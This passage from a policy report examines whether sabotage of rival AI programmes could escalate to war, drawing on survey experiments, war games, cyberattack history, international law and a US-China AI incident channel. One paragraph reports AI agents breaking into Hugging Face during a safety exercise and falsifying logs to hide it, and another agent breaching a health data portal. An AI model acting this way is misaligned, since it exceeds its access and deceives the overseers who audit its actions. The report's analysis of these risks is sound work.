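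A developer that takes the danger seriously could also make the opposite mistake and blame a rival for an ordinary fault. If sabotage caused one in a hundred serious failures, and investigators correctly recognised 90% of sabotage but wrongly suspected it in 5% of ordinary failures, then among 1,000 failures they would identify nine of the ten real attacks and raise about 50 false alarms. Only about 15% of the failures they called sabotage would actually be sabotage. If the government had believed from the start that a fifth of failures were sabotage, the same finding would make it 82% sure. A government that already expects an attack could thus retaliate for one that never happened, on evidence that a less suspicious government would have dismissed.

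## Escalation: survey experiments, war games and legal thresholds

A government that believes a rival has sabotaged its AI programme can complain, impose sanctions, sabotage something in return or go to war. No major power has publicly faced that decision, so the evidence comes from surveys, war games and responses to other cyberattacks. Most of it suggests a restrained response if nobody dies. But people take bigger risks once they think they have a secret way to disable an enemy.

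In slides on cyber strategy, the Hoover Institution (2020) quotes a common definition of escalation: a conflict becomes more intense or wider in a way that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. A state can therefore escalate by accident if it crosses a threshold that it didn't know mattered to its opponent.

### Malware and bombs in public opinion

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider (2018) used a survey experiment to test whether Americans care more about the damage an attack does or about the weapon. The nine scenarios described an attack on an American power plant by cyber, conventional or nuclear means, with consequences ranging from economic damage to loss of life. If only the damage mattered, a cyberattack and a bomb with the same consequences would draw equal support for retaliation.

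Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) that Americans were significantly less willing to answer a cyberattack with force than a conventional or nuclear attack, even when they thought the attacks equally serious. This gives an attacker who wants to stop a data centre a reason to use malware instead of a missile.

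That advantage shrinks if the attack kills people. In another survey experiment, *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das found that Americans were much more likely to support airstrikes after a cyberattack that killed people than after one that did only economic harm. Support also rose when both political parties agreed on who was responsible. This increase was smaller but applied to a wider range of responses. Few people work in a data centre, so disabling one might kill nobody. But a cyberattack on the power station that supplies it could also cut off a hospital, and the public might then care more about the hospital than about the AI.

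The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, reported an experiment in which 800 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, responded to a cyber crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted to escalate with offensive action. Sampling error alone could move the last figure by about three percentage points either way, and volunteers recruited this way don't represent the country. The researchers also ran games in which people played the governments involved. Those playing Beijing preferred to wait, collect intelligence and lobby other countries, but they were only guessing at what Chinese leaders would do.

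Schneider wrote in 2019 that cyberattacks "aren't unusually escalatory. If anything, the opposite is true" (quoted in Marks, 2019, *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*). Marks also reported that public opinion might discourage American leaders from letting a cyber conflict grow. Public opinion can only do this if the public knows about the conflict, so a president who retaliates secretly for a secret attack faces neither the public's anger nor its caution.

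Researchers do not seem to have published a survey on how people would respond to an attack on an AI facility. Many Americans dislike new data centres, so they might not want to fight over one. They might feel differently if their government told them the attack had ended the country's lead in a decisive technology. The surveys also measured opinion in the United States, so they provide very little evidence about Chinese opinion or its influence on Chinese leaders.

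### What players did with a secret weapon

The most informative war game tested whether a cyberattack on nuclear command systems, the networks leaders use to control their nuclear weapons, would make nuclear war more likely. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the game with 580 players in 115 teams (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023). They held sessions at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries, and one session online. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

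In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly gave some teams an exploit, a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told other teams that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. The remaining teams received both the exploit and this warning, or neither.

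| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used the exploit in the second scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | 0% |

Vulnerability made players more cautious, and several explained that they no longer trusted their own weapons to work. All the teams that used nuclear weapons had the exploit. Many strategists had expected the vulnerable teams to be the most dangerous, because a state that fears losing its weapons might use them first.

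The gap between 21% and 11% could easily be chance. If the researchers had divided the teams equally, each group would have had about 29, so those percentages would represent only about six teams and three. The difference in nuclear alerts in the first scenario could also easily be chance. But if the exploit made no difference, the probability that all nine teams would have it would be only about one in 700.

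The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on its command system. Nearly half of these combined the cyberattack with other means, such as air strikes or special forces. Players often chose the exploit because they thought it less escalatory than bombing and harder to trace. They trusted it more than the evidence justified, since the researchers had described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit added one to their plans anyway.

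A leader with access to a rival's AI laboratory might reason the same way. The access would seem valuable, deniable and less dangerous than a missile, so the leader might use it in a crisis even though the rival could retaliate in kind. In the game, the threat of a similar attack deterred some teams in the first scenario but very few in the second. If rival AI powers behaved like these teams, the threat of mutual sabotage would deter least when the stakes were highest, which is the situation MAIM is supposed to prevent.

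The vulnerable teams' caution also had a drawback. Some gave junior commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the launch, so that the enemy could not prevent retaliation by cutting off the leadership. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the enemy successfully attacked the command system, even if the enemy had not fired a nuclear weapon. AI developers threatened with sabotage could similarly remove safety checks that slow them down.

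The game had no opposing team. The researchers did not tell players how the neighbour responded to their plans, so the game shows how people start to escalate but not how an exchange of attacks would end. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit unusually powerful, to see whether even an extreme cyber weapon would change behaviour. Real nuclear command systems have backups, and most sabotage of an AI project would not threaten a country's survival within hours.

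### Games about AI itself

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which players run the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. After 43 games over four years, its facilitators reported that races destabilised relations between the players. They also reported that players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them, and that cybersecurity was critical to AI development. The trouble keeping agreements supports the commitment problem's prediction that rivals will find it hard to keep a bargain as the stakes rise. But these findings are based on the facilitators' experience of games that differed from one another, so they cannot show how often players resorted to sabotage.

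RAND has run a larger series of exercises on AGI, with officials, researchers and people from industry taking part. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions of about two hours each by October 2025, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 players per session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants face an urgent threat to American security or the economy that is also a step towards more advanced AI, and someone playing the national security adviser guides the discussion. In another *Infinite Potential* paper, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, with participants acting as the senior officials of the National Security Council.

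This design helps show what American officials would want to know and which options they would consider. It is less useful for predicting a war because all the participants advise the same government. A group might recommend sabotaging a Chinese project on the assumption that China would stay calm, and no one would be playing China to test that assumption.

Role-play can still capture group debate, which surveys miss. Players argue for hours, and a cautious adviser can stop a reckless one. In Schneider's game, one player acting as head of government wrote that the team had removed him for wanting to use nuclear weapons. But real leaders spend years thinking about their rivals, and they have careers, allies and families to lose. Some of these pressures would make them more careful than players, while the fear of looking weak could make them less careful. War games are therefore better for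 finding lines of reasoning that planners had overlooked than for estimating how likely a leader is to follow them.

### Why most cyberattacks have not led to war

The historical record supports the surveys. *Deescalation pathways and disruptive technology* finds that digital conflict typically does not lead to escalation, and that people in crisis experiments usually choose cyber options to calm a conflict. In the summer of 2019, for example, after Iran shot down an American drone, Donald Trump called off an air strike, and the United States carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military systems instead. Iran did not respond with a major attack.

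Lonergan writes in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* that secrecy may help to explain this restraint. If the attacker can deny responsibility, the victim can avoid a public confrontation and has time to calm down. Hackers' access to a network is also useful for spying, and a government that uses it to cause damage may lose its source of information.

There are exceptions. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. Israel was already exchanging fire with Hamas, which was far weaker, so the case is weak evidence of how the United States would respond to China. In 2022 Albania took the serious but peaceful step of breaking off diplomatic relations with Iran after a cyberattack on government services.

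The record of past attacks is only partly reassuring, because they did not resemble sabotage of a vital AI programme. Most were espionage or caused temporary disruption, and attackers usually chose them because they expected the victim to tolerate them. The average response to these attacks would be a poor guide to how states would respond if rivals attacked what they valued most.

Small risks also add up over repeated attacks. If each attack had a 2% chance of starting a war, a campaign of 20 attacks would have a 33% chance of starting at least one. Delaying a determined rival for years would probably take such a campaign. Even 100 comparable attacks without a war would not rule out a 2% risk, because that record would be statistically consistent with a risk of up to about 3% per attack.

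If both sides believed the race was decisive, they would also have weaker reasons for restraint. A victim that has lost some emails can wait before responding, but one that has been set back six months just before a rival reaches superintelligence may feel that it cannot. Keeping an attack secret would also help less if the victim had already decided that only one country had both the motive and the ability to carry it out.

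Denying a rival inputs has so far led mainly to bargaining. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the November 2026 limits on rented chips, but Trump and Xi Jinping held a friendly meeting in Shenzhen the same week. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Xi urged both countries to manage their unresolved differences and prevent escalation. Export controls are public and build up gradually, so the target has time to negotiate or retaliate through trade.

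### How sabotage could start a war anyway

The greatest danger would come from an attack that looked larger than it was. Cutting the power to a data centre could also black out a military base, since American bases rely heavily on the civilian grid. Even if the attacker meant only to stop a training run, commanders who lost power during a crisis might conclude that an invasion of Taiwan was about to begin. If they put forces on alert, the attacker could mistake this for preparation to strike first.

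Damage to networks used for nuclear command would be worse. Lonergan identifies threats to these networks as one of the few ways a cyberattack could cause escalation that neither side intended. For AI sabotage, the risk depends on what infrastructure the programmes share with the military. If armed forces run early-warning or communications software in the same data centres as commercial models, an attack on the models could temporarily disable that software too. An outsider may not know about the overlap, and the target has good reason to keep it secret.

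Victims can also blame the wrong country. Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware designed to look North Korean. A state that wanted two stronger rivals to fight could try to sabotage one rival's AI laboratory and make the other look responsible.

AI agents could also carry out an attack that no government ordered. Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might find it hard to believe that Washington had not known.

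Time pressure could make a government attack before it knows whether a rival's project is dangerous. Suppose it has secret access to the rival's laboratory and a 10% chance each month of losing that access. If it waits six months to find out, it has only a 53% chance of still having access, and it may attack early for that reason alone. The target faces time pressure too, because an attacker that has reached one system may have reached others, and the target could lose its means of retaliation if it waits for investigators to finish.

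Other countries could turn a limited attack into a wider war. A strike on a Taiwanese chip factory could bring in the United States and perhaps Japan, and a strike on an American company's data centre in the Gulf would also be an attack on the host country. A host that wants to stay neutral may be unable to, as the UAE and Bahrain found when Iran attacked the Amazon sites. Export controls also involve third countries, but they usually threaten those countries' trade rather than their territory.

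### What international law permits

The law affects escalation by influencing which responses a victim can defend to its allies. The rules form a rough scale. Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation can break the law merely by violating sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. France thinks it can, while Britain doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace.

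The rule of non-intervention is more widely accepted. It forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. The United Nations Charter also prohibits the threat or use of force, except with the target's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The United States has long claimed a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force.

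Two American legal scholars, Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, applied several of these rules to poisoning the data that China uses to develop AI. In *Attacking Big Data*, published by West Point's military law centre, the Lieber Institute, they conclude that the operation would probably not be a use of force. Like espionage, cyber sabotage is not illegal in itself. They think the United States could design some operations to slow Chinese AI without breaking international law, though they do not recommend it.

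Whether data tampering counts as unlawful intervention depends largely on the attacker's aim. Secretly degrading a model might not be coercive, because a government that does not know about the attack can hardly change its policy in response. Damaging a project to force a government to abandon it looks much more like coercion. Sabotage meant as a warning, as MAIM's supporters propose, may therefore be harder to defend legally than sabotage the target never discovers, although secret sabotage is less useful for deterrence.

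The table applies the same rules to export controls and bombing.

| Rule | Refusing to sell chips or machines | Tampering with AI data | Bombing a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | No violation | Governments disagree | Violation |
| Non-intervention | Usually no violation | Possible violation if meant to coerce | Violation if meant to coerce |
| Use of force | No | Unlikely without physical damage | Yes |
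| Armed attack | No | Very unlikely | Almost certainly |
| Anticipatory self-defence | Not needed | Would not apply to ordinary AI research | Would not justify it unless the rival was about to attack |
| Military objective | Not relevant | Relevant only in an armed conflict | In an armed conflict, depends on the site's military use |

States are generally free to decide what they sell, unless they have promised otherwise. In the same 1986 case, the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervention. Trade agreements can impose stricter duties, and China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States replied that the controls were a matter of national security.

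Malware that destroys equipment is harder to classify than malware that corrupts data. The Lieber Institute analysis notes that many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force, although no state has formally made that claim. Iran had little to gain from making the claim, which would have put it under pressure to respond. Legal uncertainty can thus help a victim that wants to avoid a war, but it could equally help a victim looking for an excuse to start one.

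Corn and Jensen also list the unproven story of the sabotaged Soviet pipeline among their precedents for peacetime sabotage. Their legal argument does not depend on it, but without it they have fewer examples of what states will tolerate.

Whether bombing is lawful depends on when a state may defend itself before an attack begins. The traditional test comes from American correspondence with Britain about the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires the need for self-defence to be instant and overwhelming and to leave no time to deliberate. According to the Lieber Institute analysis, China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, and the research probably would not usually break any other rule that could entitle the United States to take countermeasures. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a victim may use to make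 a wrongdoer stop.

The raid on the Osirak reactor is the closest precedent. Israel argued that it had acted in self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in June 1981 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. A self-defence claim would be even less persuasive for an attack on a data centre, unless the attacker could show that its rival was about to use the AI there in an attack.

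Once a war has begun, different rules govern what each side may bomb. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Iran made this kind of argument when it claimed that Amazon's Bahrain site supported American forces. A data centre that helps select targets could qualify, but the attacker would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians, including those who depend on hospitals, banks and emergency services that use the same computers. The legal case for attacking a model that might become militarily useful in two years would be much weaker.

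The Lieber Institute analysis is about American operations against China, but if the law allows Washington to secretly poison Chinese data, it also allows Beijing to do the same to American data. Each government might regard its own sabotage as lawful competition and the other's as aggression.

### A hotline and a declared policy

The United States and China have begun setting up a way to discuss AI incidents before either retaliates. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

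The two governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Both governments would first need to require their companies to report such events, and then agree on how serious an event had to be to count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

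The channel would be most useful after an accident, because the government responsible would have a reason to admit it. If an American agent escaped and damaged a Chinese network, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that the damage was accidental. A deliberate saboteur would deny responsibility, and the victim would have little reason to believe any later denial. Governments may also refuse to talk when they are angry. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

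It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He did not say that they had held the next round. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a recent first meeting of their new trade board but mentions no AI exchange. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the leaders still disagreed about how much regulation AI needed.

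Some American specialists want a declared policy as well as a hotline, so that a rival knows in advance what response to expect. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts from government, industry and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also reflects how difficult each proposal would be and how much others are already doing.

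Private companies own the most valuable American models and data centres. The government has not said how it would respond if a foreign state attacked them, and no office is responsible for deciding. Gekker and colleagues propose an internal strategy that would match different kinds of attack to proportionate responses. The government would publish only part of it, to make the warning believable without committing itself to a particular response. The government would also need a plan for cases in which intelligence agencies knew who was responsible but could not prove it publicly without exposing their sources.

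Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that naming AI facilities as strategic assets could draw attention to their value and vulnerability. The United States would also find it hard to call data poisoning an attack that deserves punishment while reserving the option to do the same to China. It could promise restraint if China did too, but neither government could easily verify that the other had stopped. A policy limited to attacks that kill people, destroy equipment or threaten nuclear command would be easier to defend and enforce, but it would leave most covert sabotage undeterred.
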